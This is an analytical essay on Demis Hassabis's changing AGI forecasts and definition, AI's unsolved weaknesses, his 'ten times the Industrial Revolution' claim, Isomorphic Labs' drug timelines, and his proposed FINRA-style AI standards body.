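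The new forecast is also close to the company's original plan. When he co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis in 2010, Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years, which would mean 2030. Hassabis said in April that they were "pretty much on track", and by October his forecast was a year or two earlier than Legg's original one. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. His definition of AGI is less demanding than Hassabis's and close to Competent AGI, so one would expect him to give an earlier date.

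### What is missing, and why the date moved

In 2026 Hassabis has repeatedly cited four weaknesses of AI besides creativity. The first is a lack of continual learning, which is learning from experience in use after training. Heise reports him saying that today's AI has a "goldfish brain". It can look something up on the internet, but this doesn't change the model, so it doesn't retain the information after the session. Memory is a related weakness. A model processes everything in its context alike, which is wasteful and expensive, whereas the brain selects what matters. He says in Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science, medicine, drug discovery* (2026) that AI can plan over the short term but not the longer term. AI is also inconsistent, winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but making mistakes in elementary maths.

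Hassabis still expects gains from scaling, meaning larger models with more compute and data, although he says they are "a bit less" than they were at first. At Davos he thought AGI might also need "one or two missing ingredients". Continual learning shows why scale alone may not be enough. If a model doesn't change with use, making it ten times larger will give it more knowledge at the start, but it still won't learn from its work. Developers can work around this by letting a model keep notes or by retraining it often, but nobody knows whether such workarounds will make a breakthrough unnecessary.

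The four unsolved weaknesses are a problem for any forecast of AGI in two to three years. If each has an 80% chance of being solved by late 2029, and the chances are independent, the chance of solving all four is only 41%. They probably aren't independent, since a good method for continual learning would also help with memory, so the combined chance would be higher. But researchers have worked on some of these problems for decades, and Hassabis has not given a separate date for any of them.

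At Stanford, Hassabis gave his best explanation for shortening his forecast. He said agents and tool use had become "genuinely useful" in people's work that year, and several things he had expected later were arriving together. This is reasonable evidence that AI is improving faster than he had assumed, but weaker evidence of progress on the missing ingredients, because a useful agent may still forget everything it learned last week.

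To explain why Hassabis shortened his forecast again in October, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) points to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May. The article doesn't quote him making that connection, and it would be a poor reason, because investors' faith in specialised drug-design software has little to do with general intelligence. Faster AI research would be a better reason. At Davos he said it was unknown whether AI could improve itself without human involvement, and METR's study of Anthropic has since given some evidence of a speed-up. Hassabis has not publicly cited that study as his reason.

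### Whether the bar moved with the date

Hassabis doesn't seem to have lowered his standard for AGI, which would make it easier to predict an earlier date. The definition in the October reports matches the one he gave in March 2025, apart from small differences in wording. In January 2025 he was already asking whether an AI could come up with relativity from what Einstein knew, a year before he turned this question into a test with a cut-off date. The version with a 1901 cut-off may be easier, but Kanchwala's October article still describes the 1911 version.

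Hassabis also kept the same standard for AGI when AI started to solve famous problems in mathematics. By autumn 2026, AI systems had proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Hassabis had said in January that solving a conjecture was not enough, so he did not add that condition later to discount the proofs.

It is less clear whether the distinction is a good one. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends a similar distinction in *LLMs can't jump*. He starts from a sketch in one of Einstein's letters, in which a scientist jumps from experience to axioms and then deduces their consequences. Mathematical proof is part of the deduction. Zahavy argues that language models are rapidly mastering deduction but are "structurally incapable" of the jump. His main example is general relativity, because there was too little data for anyone to find the theory by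 looking for patterns.

One historical case can't establish what a whole class of systems will never do, and mathematicians often have to invent something to complete a proof. Ernst Kummer's work on Fermat's last theorem in the 1840s helped create a new branch of number theory. An AI that finds a proof after decades of human failure has done something original, even if people posed the question. To be evidence of the kind of originality Hassabis wants, a proof would have to contain a new idea that mathematicians go on to use elsewhere. Computer checking can't show that. As *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes, it confirms only that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, and people must still judge whether the statement captures the intended problem and what the proof explains.

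There is even less evidence of AI inventing theories in physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. It lists AI discoveries of the first two kinds and puts a question mark under the third, which includes general relativity. AlphaFold is in the first group because it makes predictions without offering a theory of how proteins fold.

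Hassabis is also cautious because AI can check its answers in mathematics and coding, while a prediction in natural science may need an experiment. The need for experiments matters a great deal for new physics but less for his own test. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newton's predictions, and general relativity accounts for the difference, so an AI with the 1911 cut-off could check its theory against numbers it had already read.

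### Interests on both sides

Hassabis is chief scientist of a company that sells AI, and an early date for AGI makes its products and shares more attractive. In the February transcript he says that building models like Gemini is "on the shortest path to AGI". He himself said at Stanford that some rivals were far too certain in their pronouncements and might have ulterior motives, such as raising money. Google can pay for its research out of revenue, so he has less need to impress investors than the head of a start-up.

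Caution can be good for business too. In early 2025, when many people thought Google was behind OpenAI, a distant AGI meant Google had time to catch up. Saying that breakthroughs are still missing also favours the company with the most researchers. In Versolexis's transcript of the April podcast, Hassabis credits Google and DeepMind with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI and says he would back them to make any that are missing. Since he has business reasons to give either an early or a late date, his interests are a poor guide to whether his forecast is too early or too late. His record doesn't help much either, because his older forecasts were vague. In May 2023 he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", according to Fortune (2023), and both believers and sceptics could claim to have been right about such a forecast.

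When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that humanity had entered the AGI era, 程 reports. Seven weeks later, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away. The two could still agree about what the model can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and a system could outperform people at most of that work without producing a new theory of physics.

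Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave an even shorter forecast three days after Brockman. Asked on a podcast how many years away AGI was, he said he thought it was here now. He then said there was zero chance that thousands of AI agents could build a company like Nvidia on their own. People built Nvidia, so Huang was describing something short of AGI as Hassabis defines it.

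## How fast Hassabis expects AI to change society

Hassabis's dates are for when AGI might exist. His forecast of how quickly it would then change people's lives is separate. He often says that AI is overhyped in the short term and underhyped in the long term, and that AGI will be like the Industrial Revolution, but ten times bigger and ten times faster.

### Overhyped now, underrated later

In April 2024 Hassabis complained to the Financial Times that the money pouring into AI had brought "hype" and "maybe some grifting", as Sloan (2024) reports in *Is AI the new crypto?* By October he was saying that AI might be overhyped in the near term, because ChatGPT's success had set off a frenzy among investors, but was "still massively underrated in the long term", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*. On a podcast covered in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind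 CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped*, he described the short-term hype as start-ups claiming AI could do things it couldn't yet do and venture capitalists chasing their "crazy ideas". He thought people underrated AGI and what it might do for disease, clean energy and the climate.

At a festival in London in June 2025, Hassabis said that in about ten years AI would have changed far more than people could imagine, and he compared its effect on work to electrification in the 1880s, according to heise's *Nobel Prize winner*. In April 2026 Harry Stebbings, host of the 20VC podcast, asked him about the common saying that people expect too much of one year and too little of ten. Hassabis agreed, saying that AI was "a bit overhyped" today and for the next year, but that people still didn't appreciate how revolutionary it would be over about ten years. This is close to Amara's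 law, named after the American futurist Roy Amara, which applies the same idea to any new technology.

Nobody can test the remark as it stands, because both of its time periods depend on when he says it. "About ten years" ended in 2035 when he said it in London and in 2036 when he said it to Stebbings. "Hype" is also ambiguous. If it means valuations, one test is whether AI companies have lost, say, a third of their value by April 2027. If it means claims about ability, the test is whether models have fallen short of what people expected of them in April 2026. These tests could easily give different results.

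The two halves also conflict if hype refers to valuations. Share prices depend on expected profits many years ahead, so if investors underrate AI over ten years, they should be paying too little for it now. Both halves can still be true if investors are backing the wrong companies, as many did with internet start-ups in the late 1990s, and Hassabis's complaint about "crazy ideas" fits this explanation. But it is harder for him to argue this than it used to be, because under his October forecast AGI could arrive from late 2028, only about 18 months after the end of the year in which he considers AI overhyped.

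### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

In 2025 Hassabis told the Guardian that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", as quoted in PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims*. In April 2026 he added that it would unfold over a decade instead of a century. At Stanford in June he described it as a century of change within ten years, 澎湃新闻 reports. These wordings sound alike but differ by a factor of ten. Counting the Industrial Revolution as one unit of change over 100 years, the possible readings are:

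| Reading | Amount of change | Time | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Industrial Revolution | 1 | 100 years | 1 |
| A century of change in a decade | 1 | 10 years | 10 |
| Ten times the change in a tenth of the time | 10 | 10 years | 100 |
| Ten times the change at ten times the rate | 10 | 100 years | 10 |

His mention of a decade rules out the last row, but he has used wordings that fit each of the two before it.

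Hassabis also doesn't specify what quantity the comparison multiplies. As a simplified illustration, if income per person had doubled over the century of the Industrial Revolution, it would have grown by 0.7% a year. The same change in a decade would require growth of 7.2% a year. Ten times the change in a decade would require 27% a year if that means an increase ten times as large, or 100% a year if it means income doubling ten times. Nordhaus, one of the sceptical economists in the April 2025 safety paper, thought that even 20% was at least a century away. Hassabis usually attaches a "perhaps" or a "maybe" to the comparison, and it is better read as an expression of scale than as a growth forecast.

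In the Guardian interview, Hassabis said that he didn't know whether AGI would come in a single moment and that it "may be a gradual thing". A gradual arrival is compatible with the speed of change he expects, because small steps can follow one another quickly. Approximate continuity is compatible with an acceleration in AI research for the same reason.

In May 2026 Hassabis said that humanity was already in "the foothills of the singularity", a line that The Decoder describes as widely debated. The singularity usually means the point when AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer foresee what comes next. Hassabis uses the word more loosely in his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, where he equates it with a new age for humanity. McDowell reports that he said at Stanford that people would recognise the foothills ten years from now. The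 metaphor places the steepest change ahead, so modest effects today don't contradict him. The line is also partly meant to persuade. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), he has acknowledged adopting a more urgent tone so that governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously.

### From AlphaFold to a medicine

Hassabis is most specific about the steps between an AI breakthrough and its benefits when he talks about drugs. Developing one can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

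AlphaFold was the first step. Hassabis explains in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures over several decades, and that AlphaFold learned enough from them to predict, within a year, the structures of all 200 million known proteins. A protein's shape helps researchers see where a drug might act, but they still have to find a compound that binds there, does what they want and isn't toxic. AlphaFold 3 went further by predicting how pairs of molecules interact.

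Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to work on the rest of the design process. Its drug design engine also estimates how tightly a compound will bind, which helps chemists decide which compounds to make. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), the engine places a small molecule correctly about half the time on the molecular structures least like its training data, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. The gap is smaller for more familiar structures. These figures come from the company's own technical report and measure predictions about molecules, not effects on patients.

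Human trials of AI-designed drugs have taken longer than Hassabis planned. In January 2025 he said that "we'll hopefully have some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials" by the end of that year (Gulf News, *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year*). A year later he expected the first trials by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). In May he told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical work, Quartz reports. That is possible, but he also said at the time "That's the plan", and pre-clinical work would have been a much smaller promise.

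On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology. Hassabis said the money would help move its first programmes "towards clinical trials". The company did not name the first drug or give a date for the first dose. With six weeks of the year left, it had not yet shown that it would meet even the later deadline.

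The later steps matter because AI speeds up only part of the process. Suppose a drug takes 15 years to develop, six of them before the first human trial. If AI eliminated those six years, development would still take nine years, which is only 1.7 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would leave 18 months for everything, including trials in which doctors may need to follow patients for longer than that.

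Hassabis accepts this. In Versolexis's transcript of the April podcast, he says he expects the complete design engine within five to ten years. A few dozen AI-designed drugs would then have to go through the whole process so that regulators could compare the models' predictions with the results. Perhaps ten years later, regulators might trust the predictions enough to skip animal tests or raise doses more quickly. Counting from April 2026, that would be between 2041 and 2046, well outside the decade in which AGI is supposed to outdo the Industrial Revolution. He hopes AI can also help with trials, by simulating parts of human metabolism and selecting patients whose genes suit the drug, but he doesn't estimate how much time this would save.

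Other companies' results don't yet settle whether AI designs better drugs. The few AI drugs that have reached trials tend to do better than traditional ones in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but Bilodeau notes that the advantage may not last into later phases. A candidate from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial.

Hassabis has been just as cautious about science as a whole. In the conversation with Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, he says that AI will be a tool "for the next decade or so". He expects human experts to supply the hypotheses, and says AI may make those experts ten or a hundred times more efficient. This is hard to reconcile with a good chance of AGI by 2031, because an AGI that met his definition would come up with hypotheses itself.

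### What sets the pace

On the April podcast, Hassabis said that AI would definitely disrupt jobs. Better-paid jobs replaced many of those lost to earlier technologies. He called this the normal course, but he thinks AGI will be bigger than any of those technologies. He did not say when the new jobs would appear. If a century of change happens in a decade, old jobs could disappear much faster than people can retrain.

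According to METR, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and according to Cotra, this takes researchers working about ten times as fast. If both are right, most of the researchers' extra speed does not carry through to the company's results. Anthropic's staff build the tools and have every reason to use them, so a hospital or a tax office would probably lose more of the gain.

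These losses are central to the main rival view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They sort opinions by whether someone takes AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. People who take only the potential seriously are "technological determinists", who expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies in this group, citing predictions that a century of progress will fit into a few years.

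Hassabis's "century in a decade" is a milder version of such a prediction, but his timetable for drugs shows that he takes obstacles seriously. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity as a "normal" technology despite its enormous effects, and Hassabis also compares AI to electricity. Factories took decades to rearrange their work around electric motors, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' view of how fast AI will change society.

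Hassabis's best reply is that an AGI could do some of the reorganising. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around itself, a system with every human cognitive ability could plan the new process, write the software and train the staff. Founders could also build new companies around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that were slow to change. This is a serious answer where the delay comes from mental work, but a much weaker one where it comes from monitoring patients, building power stations or persuading a legislature. People may also refuse to hand over decisions.

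The disagreement is therefore about how much of the delay comes from work that an AI could do. In software, most of the delay may come from such work, but in medicine, by Hassabis's own account, much of it does not. His comparison with the Industrial Revolution covers all of society, so it holds only if the slow sectors also change fast. The evidence so far better supports Kapoor and colleagues' view, but all of it comes from systems that fall short of AGI as Hassabis defines it.

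### Whether "overhyped today" held up

The year that Hassabis called overhyped runs until April 2027. If he meant that people expected too much of the models, he was probably wrong, judging by the first eight months. AI has since proved famous mathematical conjectures, and in June the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) recounts. Hassabis shortened his own forecast for AGI in October, which suggests that progress had exceeded his expectations too.

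He was closer to right if he meant effects on everyday life, at least in medicine. Bilodeau reports that few AI drugs had even reached clinical trials by July. Isomorphic's own drugs were still in preclinical work in November.

Valuations are harder to judge. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May and $5 billion in November before announcing any human trials. Investors may be overpaying, or they may have correctly seen that the company will be worth far more in ten years, which Hassabis says people fail to appreciate. Henriques (2026) makes a similar distinction in the title of an October commentary, *The AI payoff is real. The timeline is the problem*. A fall in prices before April 2027 would support Hassabis's case, but it wouldn't show that the technology was overrated in the long run.

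### Preparing before AGI arrives

Hassabis concludes that governments and companies should use the time before AGI to set up a way to test it. His July essay proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

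The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier-class". At first, companies would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception, and would be updated perhaps every quarter. Once the tests proved reliable, any frontier model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt. If the dangers grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

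He told Axios that the body should ideally be operating before the end of 2026, and that within 18 months open-source models could have dangerous cyber capabilities and even more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a self-regulatory body on the same model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

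The plan has two gaps. First, testing models before release would miss those a company keeps for its own research, which could do the most to speed up AI development. The power to coordinate a slowdown could help with this, but the essay doesn't say what would trigger a slowdown or how the body would enforce it. Second, a rule about the American market can't stop people elsewhere from using an open model they have already downloaded. Hassabis hopes the American scheme will lead to international standards, which would help.

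In October he told the Wall Street Journal that legislating before people understand the technology would almost inevitably produce the wrong regulation, which is "worse than no regulation" in 澎湃新闻's account. Similarly, in July he wanted tests to be shown to work before they became compulsory. Waiting is risky if he is right that AGI is two to three years away, because even a one-year voluntary trial would use up a third to a half of the time left.

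The standards body would also do nothing about jobs or the distribution of wealth. The July essay leaves the economic questions to society as a whole. On the April podcast, Hassabis floated some ideas, such as having pension funds or sovereign wealth funds buy shares in AI companies so that everyone owns a part.

The DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's new forum for these questions, opened on 16 September 2026 with Legg as managing editor, alongside Manyika and Hassabis, according to Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. It is essentially a place to publish essays, with no power to test models or set rules. The institute describes itself as a platform for ideas about a world with AGI and states that its pieces are not Google's official view. Its first essays include Hassabis's July proposal, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan's defence of keeping AI reasoning readable,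 and Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas's evaluation of eleven policies for managing the economic disruption that AI may cause.
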